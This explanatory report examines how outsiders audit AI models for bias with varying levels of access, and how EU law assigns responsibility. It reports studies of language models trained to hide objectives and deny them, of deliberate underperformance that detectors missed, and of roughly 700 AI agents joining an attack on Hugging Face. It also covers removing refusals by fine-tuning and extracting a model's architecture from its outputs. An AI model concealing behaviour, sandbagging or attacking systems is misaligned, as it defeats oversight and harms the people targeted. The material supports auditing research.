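The swapped responses are a problem for Cen and Alur's guarantee. Both answers were plausible, so an auditor who saw only predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Internal access helped, but adding up the average gains gives an AUC of only about 0.69. Those averages include auditors with a single query per model, so a well-resourced auditor would do better.

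Detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone revealed the swap almost every time. The activations in this test really did come from the substitute input, but a more determined developer could fake those too. Goyal and colleagues did not test two other possible checks. An auditor with the weights could run the model on the original input and compare the answers, if the weights were those of the deployed model. An auditor without them might query the product as an ordinary customer and look for differences.

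The synthetic classifiers are tiny compared with an X-ray backbone, so the exact figures may not carry over. The language models in the third task are more realistic, and there a little internal access made up for having far fewer examples. Auditors with 100 examples and one hidden layer reached an AUC of 0.92, while those with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers reached 0.90. For one model, Mistral, however, more examples could make up for the missing layers.

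But the lie detectors didn't generalise well. With full access and the most data, their AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. Training on more examples made the results on new kinds slightly worse. The training lies all came from models instructed to deceive, so the detectors may partly have learned to detect the effects of that instruction.

### Finding planted flaws

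A real auditor often has one model to examine and doesn't know what is wrong with it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) came closer to this situation. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies and planted a flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, which reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

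OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could write code that sent invented patients to a model and received predictions, but it couldn't see the model itself. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, which amounts to 23 of 24 models because the three runs on each model always agreed. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds to look for. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to search for those kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The experiment didn't test how well Astra finds kinds of flaw that the prompt doesn't mention.

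Astra also reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, although they had expected no more than 10% to fail. The test measured the model's average behaviour and required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds for subgroups and jumps. On closer inspection, 412 of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, and 79 described behaviour that occurred only for some patients. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described problems that the researchers couldn't find in the model.

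Astra found the planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, and in 11 of those 21, the first problem listed wasn't found in the model. A regulator who didn't know whether a model was flawed therefore couldn't rely on the first problem listed, but could check each one with further queries.

Seeing the weights made little difference in a small test on two neural networks. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each network. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when Astra had the weights, and 94.7% when it had only queries. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the test did not measure how well Astra could find faults.

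*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study with simulated patients, compared access to a biased model's predictions alone with access to its weights. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home. The network underestimated the risk for this group, about 4% of patients. When Astra had a tool for calculations, it found the group in all six runs, and it did equally well with either kind of access.

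Without the tool, access to the weights didn't always let Astra identify a planted relationship in larger networks. Under the default instruction, it succeeded in four of six runs on networks with 3,457 weights. With the tool, it succeeded in all six runs with the weights and all six without them.

These models were unusually easy to query. They returned exact log-odds, which is closer to grey-box access than to seeing only "high risk" or "low risk", and Astra could submit large batches of invented patients. Their inputs were named quantities such as age and blood pressure, so Astra could change one and hold the rest fixed, whereas an auditor can't change only the patient's sex in an X-ray.

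An auditor also can't tell from queries alone whether an unusual prediction is wrong. In the farmers' case, an auditor can find that the model predicts lower risk for these women than their other characteristics imply. The auditor needs reliable patient data to learn whether the women really die less often or the records missed their deaths, and would still need it with access to the weights. In the stroke study, Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that went beyond established risk factors, and only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

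### When a language model conceals its behaviour

Some language models behave badly only in certain situations and deny it when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, failed.

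Only one team in the game had to work without internal access. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell from the game how much the weights alone helped, though people often cite it as evidence for the value of internal access.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the contest many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a form of unequal treatment in which the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

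With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to activations. Letting the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format, raised the rate to 58.0%. Making it write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and writing the first words of its reply for it gave 51.6%. In each case, a second model generated many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques worked no better than chat.

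Tools that used activations did worse overall, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. With one tool, which steered the model's activations towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

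A black-box tool can reveal hidden behaviour, such as the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this favouritism through chat, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the agent made the model write messages from imaginary users, some of those users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

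These techniques still require more control than many customers have. A hosted chat service may not let them remove the chat format, write the start of the model's reply or have the model speak as the user. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would be closer to the 35.5% result.

Tools that use internal access have since caught up. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool with internal access. The lead may be narrower, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool.

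*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better version of honesty steering, which found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The best black-box tool in AuditBench had already found 83% to 87% on those models.

Fine-tuning the target model can also expose its hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and dropped six that didn't show their supposed behaviour clearly enough, so the result covers only fairly strong behaviours.

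Internal access does not guarantee a successful audit. Shenoy and colleagues describe another game, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. None of the ten detection methods identified these models reliably, even though some used activations or further training.

### Tracing the cause and testing a repair

Once an auditor has measured a gap, queries can narrow down which people it affects, as Astra did with the women farmers. Queries are less useful for finding which part of the model produces the gap. No auditor in the experiments above had to find that part, so the evidence that internal access helps with this comes mainly from work on repairs. For example, Karvonen and Marks removed most of the large racial gaps in interview rates by editing activations, which is good evidence that the signals they edited were driving the decisions.

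Other causes, such as labels that missed some deaths, lie outside the model. An auditor with the weights but no documents might trace a gap to certain features and still not know why the model learned them.

To check a repair, an auditor first repeats the original measurement on test cases the developer hasn't seen, which makes it harder to pass by correcting only the answers to a known test. A model that passes can still lose the repair when it is trained further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training, and PEFTDebias found that debiasing can also weaken during later training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test for this before a customer discovers it.

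An auditor may also want to know whether a better repair was possible. In Liu and Yang's earlier study, Astra had to return a complete edited network, which it could attempt only with the weights. With predictions alone, it could have reported that the model underestimated the farmers' risk, but it couldn't have tested a correction inside the network.

### What embeddings add to an audit

Embeddings let an auditor examine the backbone separately from the head. If the hospital's vendor sells a finished classifier, queries reveal only the combined result of the backbone and head. With the embeddings, an auditor can train new heads to check whether the vendor's head is at fault, or inspect the features themselves, as Glocker and colleagues did.

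Goyal and colleagues' results for the last hidden layer are the closest evidence on how much this helps. Access to that layer did little to improve estimates of a parity gap, but it helped to catch swapped responses and gave most of the benefit of internal access for detecting lies. In all three tasks, the auditor also saw the model's ordinary outputs. An embedding service, however, may return no predictions, so there is no decision to audit until someone adds a prediction head.

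An auditor can also use embeddings to detect when a provider changes a model. The auditor saves the embeddings of a fixed set of X-rays and requests new ones for the same images each month. An update to the backbone will usually alter many of the thousands of numbers in each embedding, even if every patient still gets the same label. Comparing the embeddings does not show whether the new version is fairer, so the auditor would have to measure the gaps again.

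All of this depends on the embeddings coming from the model being audited. OpenAI's embedding service uses a separate model from its chat products, so an auditor who found no trace of gender in those embeddings would learn almost nothing about how a chat model screens job applicants.

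## Why do developers withhold weights, and what could they offer instead?

If developers published their weights, hospitals, employers and auditors could try all the methods described so far, as long as they had the data and computing power. Google published weights for CXR Foundation, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their strongest language models, and they have serious reasons to. Some of those reasons hardly apply to an X-ray model, and developers could give outsiders much more than a basic interface without letting them download the weights.

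### What a developer risks by publishing weights

Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. Frontier models now cost far more. A rival with the weights could sell the same service without spending that money. Withholding the weights also lets developers see how people use their models, which helps them improve the next version. Developers of open models generally don't get this information.

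Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets as a main reason companies resist giving auditors more access. Even ordinary outputs can reveal some of these secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite an attack that recovers details of a language model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. In its last step, the model multiplies a vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a raw score for each of the V words or word parts in its vocabulary. The lists of scores therefore lie in a space of at most h dimensions, even though each list has V entries and V is much larger than h. Someone who collects more than h varied lists will usually find that only h of them are linearly independent, which reveals h, the width of the network. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider might use them to reconstruct some of the weights.

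Customers can also copy a model by training another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. A rival with a million public X-rays could request an embedding of each and train its own network to return the same numbers. The developer can limit requests or forbid copying in its terms of use, but it can't hide the embeddings from the customers who pay for them.

Misuse is a bigger worry with language models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it. Customers of a provider's fine-tuning service can sometimes weaken refusals too, but the provider can inspect their training examples and close their accounts.

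A developer can fix a dangerous fault in a hosted model for every user at once, or switch the model off, but once it releases the weights, it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Restricting who may download the weights doesn't help much. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved users in 2023, but the weights soon spread beyond them. A developer that isn't sure what its model can do therefore has a good reason to wait, since it can still release the weights later.

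Models can also memorise parts of their training data. Goyal and colleagues cite work that extracted such data using only an interface. Someone with the weights could try as often as they liked without anyone noticing. This matters most when the data include medical records or private messages.

### The case for open weights

Kapoor and colleagues describe several benefits of open weights that are directly relevant to bias. People with the weights can fine-tune or prune a model as they like, while a closed developer's service tends to cost more and allows only the changes the developer supports. They can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient data to an outside company. They can also keep a fixed copy, which lets other researchers repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model.

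Open weights also let users decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, instead of leaving the developer to decide for everyone. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing disease and an employer that wants equal interview rates may want to repair a model differently, and each can do so if it has the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace how a bias passed from the data into the model. Some of them work at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models, so they aren't neutral. But the paper takes the risks seriously and proposes a way to assess them.

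The paper's test is for marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what already exists. An analyst starts by naming the threat and the likely attacker, then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences people have. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily people could adapt their defences, and states the remaining assumptions. The analyst can also compare the open model with a closed one, whose safeguards may fail too.

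Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples themselves. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models as well. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone, and it is hard to stop them.

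The cybersecurity assessment is now out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model to automate the search for vulnerabilities. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained the ability to run code on its servers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models involved were closed, but OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what they could do. Anyone with the weights of an equally capable model could disable its safeguards too.

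An incomplete study of misuse also doesn't show that the added risk is small. As in Cen and Alur's statistical tests, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Because a release is permanent, there is a good argument for requiring the developer to show that it is safe, at least for the most capable models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen risks.

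### X-ray models and language models

The same test gives a very different result for a chest X-ray backbone. CXR Foundation returns embeddings, so it has no refusals to remove and can't help anyone plan an attack. Someone could train a probe to infer patients' race or sex from their X-rays, but Yang and colleagues already did that with CheXzero, which anyone can download, so publishing another such backbone adds little risk.

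Privacy is a better reason for caution in medicine. Google trained CXR Foundation partly on private images from Illinois and India. In Askari and Golnari's experiments, an attacker could often tell whether a patient's X-rays had been used to train a small classifier on top of the embeddings. This doesn't show whether a backbone's weights expose the patients in its pretraining data. A developer could try such attacks on its own backbone before deciding whether to publish the weights.

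The permanence of a release also matters for a medical model. If Google found a serious bias in the open version of CXR Foundation, hospitals that had downloaded it might go on using it for years. Google could replace a hosted version for everyone in a day, although the hospitals would then have to retrain and recheck the heads they had built on it.

A developer that publishes a frontier language model's weights so that an employer can remove a racial bias also lets others remove the model's refusals. But the employer may not need a frontier model. Karvonen and Marks's repair worked on open Gemma and Mistral models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and a model of that size may be good enough at sorting résumés. The conflict is much harder to avoid for work that only the most capable models do well.

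### Richer outputs and remote training

In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed a middle way called structured access. The developer keeps the model and lets people use it through controlled channels, with permissions that vary by user. An ordinary embedding interface is a simple example. Researchers have since proposed channels that let outsiders do much more.

Developers could most easily return more of what the model already computes, such as patch vectors, in which Muthyala and colleagues found signs of small lesions, or features from several layers, which Gupta and colleagues' best head used. Users could then build better heads but still couldn't change the backbone.

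However, richer outputs would make it easier for a rival to train an imitation of the model. For an image with 4,096 patches and 768 numbers per patch, the provider would return 3.1 million numbers, 128 times as many as in CXR Foundation's larger embedding. The provider could reduce this risk by returning patch vectors only for regions the user selects, or only to customers it has vetted.

Changing the backbone takes training, which the developer could run on its own servers. In the simplest version, the hospital uploads X-rays, labels and patient groups along with a loss function that penalises the gap between groups. This goes beyond the fine-tuning services that companies sell now.

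The two sides could also share the calculation, an approach called split learning. The gradient for the backbone combines ∂J/∂zᵢ, which the hospital can compute, with ∂zᵢ/∂θ, which the developer can. At each training step, the developer would send embeddings for a batch of X-rays, and the hospital would return ∂J/∂zᵢ for each one. The developer would then finish the calculation and update the backbone. Split learning would work for adversarial training, group DRO and HSIC penalties, because the hospital needs only embeddings, labels and groups to do its part.

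With split learning, the hospital would have to send the X-rays but not any patient's race or diagnosis, though the gradients might reveal something about both. The developer wouldn't disclose any weights, but it would have to store a separate version of the backbone, or at least a LoRA add-on, for each customer. It would also be training on gradients that it couldn't easily inspect. That seems acceptable for an X-ray model. With a language model, a customer could send gradients that train away refusals, so the developer would have to test every model before letting the customer use it.

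### Experiments on the developer's premises

Researchers often want to examine or edit activations without training anything. In those cases, an outsider could write a short program that specifies which activations to record or overwrite, and the developer's server could run it alongside the model. Karvonen and Marks could in principle have tested their repair on GPT-4o or Claude this way, with the server making the edits and returning only the hiring decisions.

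How much the developer gives away depends on what the server sends back. Raw activations from millions of inputs would help someone reconstruct parts of the model, while a probe's accuracy or the size of a gap would reveal very little. Limiting the output would slow the work, though, because researchers often find problems in raw data they hadn't planned to collect.

Charnock and colleagues describe two technical tools. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without exposing its contents, even to the computer's owner. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Such a proof could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help with swapped responses, which Goyal and colleagues' auditors couldn't detect from predictions alone. But both methods are still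 slow for large models, and secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

Otherwise, the outsiders can visit the developer. Other industries have secure rooms where visitors read documents under supervision, using temporary accounts, with a log of every file they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire.

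A site visit protects the weights better than a remote connection and lets the visitors talk to the people who built the model. But it also takes up staff time, and the developer can easily limit what the visitors see and how long they stay.

### Letting in selected people

Instead of releasing weights, some developers give selected researchers special accounts. They check who the applicants are and what they plan to do, then raise usage limits or remove filters for those they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government AI institutes in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety filters to test, along with details of how the filters work. An auditor looking for bias could use similar access to test a hiring model without its filters.

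Researchers without an invitation have to work as ordinary customers, and their tests may break the terms of use. An auditor who sends thousands of nearly identical résumés might look like an abuser and lose the account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who probe models also face legal threats, which led to calls in 2024 for a safe harbour. This is a promise by the developer not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith.

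A safe harbour doesn't require the developer to reveal anything new, because the researchers see only what customers see. It protects people who test a model without being chosen by its developer. Brundage and colleagues want these protections to apply only to auditors who follow established practices, so that people can't excuse careless or harmful work by calling it research.

Embedded evaluators have the closest relationship with a developer. They work inside the company for some time and examine its practices as well as its models. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for such evaluators, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to take part and to use several organisations with different expertise. According to the letter, evaluators should have full editorial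 control and no other significant business with the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find.

Developers have described outside assessment more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, wrote that third parties can confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". That wording leaves developers free to decide when an assessment would be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they choose.

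### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that evaluators and companies can describe access more precisely. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and matched them to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | AL1 | What AL2 adds | What AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and output probabilities | Activations, gradients and training with the evaluator's own loss function |
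| Information about training data | Excluded topics and included hazardous ones | Nothing more | A detailed breakdown and an account of how the developer selected the data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | The same | More than 20 working days |
| Where it might be suitable | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried AL3's internal access on a closed model. Evaluators often got less time than even AL1 allows, and they had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

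The levels only partly suit research on bias. AL1 lets an auditor measure a gap in hiring decisions, because that measurement depends more on data than on internal access. But AL2 doesn't list embeddings, even though Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access elsewhere in the paper. A researcher who wanted to train new heads or probes would have to request embeddings separately or wait for AL3. Only AL3 allows the custom loss functions that many debiasing methods need.

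The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation without specifying levels. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least to be able to make open-ended queries, and ideally to have access to the model's internals, with enough time and computing power to explore. They should also decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Charnock and colleagues add that the Forum thinks evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if customers can.

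The public can't judge how far to trust an audit's results from the auditors' access alone, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how much an audit relied on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors at the next level see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the model changes enough to invalidate them.

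Bias gets little attention in these schemes. Brundage and colleagues cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A racial gap in hiring could count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor could finish the work without measuring it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

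### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack shows how such access can work. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began a two-day visit to OpenAI on July 29, 2026 and returned twice in August, for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test had contributed. It also chose the dates the investigation would cover.

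The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI provided the data they asked for.

They still received far more than an interface would have shown. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions with their unedited written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this, they estimated that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors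 could use the same kind of check on any records that a company selects for them.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 of the records, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied most of the rest on the third visit, after METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and the investigators substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first offered, the investigators would have based their conclusions on less than a quarter of the records they eventually had.

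There was also too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR had the right to describe the terms of the investigation, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report mentions. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report.

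METR praised OpenAI for its openness, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that no rule required the company to disclose this much. But METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says these considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

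The records were probably more useful than queries would have been for establishing what had already happened. Queries help show what a model would do in other circumstances, which the investigation didn't cover. An auditor investigating a complaint about a hiring model would need records of the applications and decisions, and also a working copy of the same version of the model to test whether changing an applicant's name changes the decision. The auditor couldn't run that test if the developer had deleted the old version or blocked access to it.

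### Getting from an audit to a repair

METR's investigation also didn't cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI could correct it. But even an audit that finds the cause and tests a remedy doesn't fix anything for the model's users.

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a closed language model's hiring decisions depend on race, then removes the racial gap by applying affine concept editing on the developer's servers. An employer that uses the model will still screen applicants with the unedited version unless the developer serves the edited one or lets the employer run it.

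A developer could store a repair for each customer and apply it whenever that customer uses the model. This could take few resources, because affine concept editing needs only one direction and one midpoint for each layer and attribute. For a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation vector, a repair for race would take about 640,000 numbers, far fewer than the model's billions of weights.

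A developer that accepted customers' directions for editing the model's internal representations would have to check them first, because a customer could submit a direction that suppresses refusals and call it a repair for racial bias. The developer could instead offer a few repairs it has tested itself, but employers would then depend on its choice of which biases to correct and how to measure them.

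Repairing the main model for everyone would be simpler than maintaining a separate version for hiring, but it could cause harm in other uses. A model should ignore sex when assessing job applicants but may need to take it into account when answering medical questions. A separate version for hiring would avoid this conflict, as long as the developer kept it available and updated the repair whenever the underlying model changed.

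The developer would have to offer the hospital embeddings from the repaired backbone as a regular service. The hospital would also have to retrain and recheck its head, as it would after any update to the backbone. If the hospital could run the backbone itself, it could decide when to switch to the repaired version. A secure enclave on the hospital's computers might eventually allow this without exposing the weights, and the X-rays wouldn't have to leave the building.

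### Who gets access

When developers choose who gets access, a few organisations get most of it. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Few university groups could pay $400,000 for six days of analysis. A hospital that finds a gap in its own patients' results is even less likely to be invited, although it may know more about those patients than any professional evaluator.

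Evaluators who do get access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't prevent developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. He also criticises its employment checks, which miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. METR's comments about its own drafting decisions suggest that the concern about future access is real, even when an evaluator takes no payment and is open about the pressure.

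Adan and colleagues studied who controlled evaluations in 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. They separated control over the design of a test from control over the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. African researchers often supplied data, knowledge of local languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Some projects designed their own evaluations but relied on resources that others could withdraw, and these were at most partly independent. The study relied on published documents, so it may have missed informal arrangements.

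The same division of work appeared in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, where the institutes that led each test also ran the models. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Its staff co-authored the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record of the institute running any of the models.

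This could limit which biases people find. Researchers in Kenya may be the first to suspect that a model treats Kiswahili speakers unfairly, but they can't investigate if someone else decides which tests to run. Free credits help only while they last, and Adan and colleagues count them as partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a separate body that could revoke their status. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would also provide funding, which could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. But accreditation could exclude small groups if only established organisations could afford to meet the requirements. Safe harbours and open weights avoid this problem because they let people test a model without waiting for a developer to choose them.

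## Who is legally responsible for bias in a model they cannot change?

Developers mostly decide who can access their models, but they rarely bear the main legal responsibility for bias against patients or job applicants. Discrimination law usually holds the organisation making the decision responsible, and newer AI rules add duties for the company that sells the finished tool, though both may be unable to change the model's weights.

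Suppose a device maker builds an effusion detector on a closed X-ray encoder and sells it to hospitals, and an employer screens applicants with a closed language model. Both find a racial gap in their results that they can't remove by training a new classification head or improving the prompt.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. These include recruitment tools, and medical devices that an outside body must check before sale. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties.

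Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, a provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Where appropriate, it must also tell deployers how well the system works for specific groups. A provider that learns its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act doesn't set a maximum performance gap between groups.

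The device maker is a provider under the EU AI Act. It can check the labelled X-rays it used to train the head, but only the encoder's developer has the pretraining data, and Article 10 doesn't make clear how far a provider is responsible for data it has never seen. If the bias comes from the encoder and no head can correct it, the device maker may have to withdraw the product.

If an employer buys a screening product from a software company, that company is the provider. But if the employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and the Act treats the employer as the provider. The employer then has all of a provider's duties, even though it can access the model only through a text box.

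These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start date to December 2, 2027 for recruitment tools and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

This exemption could discourage repairs, because retraining a backbone to narrow a racial gap might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. A device maker could also lose the exemption if the developer updates a hosted backbone.

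The Commission may reduce the device maker's duties before they take effect. By August 2027, it must specify which requirements it will limit for products already covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well. It can limit the bias rules in Article 10 and the rules on help from suppliers, among others.

### What does the model's developer owe them?

Article 25 comes closest to connecting the duty to prevent bias with the means to do so. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

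The device maker could argue that it can't comply without patch vectors, subgroup results or a way to fine-tune the encoder. The developer could reply that test results and documents are enough. The Act doesn't settle this, because it requires the two companies to specify the access needed in an agreement but doesn't list what that access includes. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

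Another part of Article 25 covers the employer that turned a chatbot into a hiring tool. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate, describe known limitations and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

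Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, which have applied since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. The Act's annexes also require developers to document how they detect biases in the data, but only for regulators, not for companies that build on the model.

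The device maker probably won't get even this documentation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model as "general-purpose" only if it took a great deal of computing power to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. An encoder that returns only embeddings of chest X-rays is unlikely to qualify, so the device maker would have to rely on its written agreement.

Testing for racial bias also requires data about race, which EU privacy law restricts. Since July 27, 2026, the amended Act has allowed providers and deployers to use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The new article doesn't oblige deployers to do this testing.

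One condition, that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, seems to bar users of closed models from uploading patients' race to a developer's fine-tuning service. Split learning would fit this condition better, since the race labels would stay with the hospital or device maker. But the X-rays are also health data, so sending them to the developer would need its own legal basis.

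### What can regulators demand to see?

The European Commission has the strongest right of access. *Article 92* allows its AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

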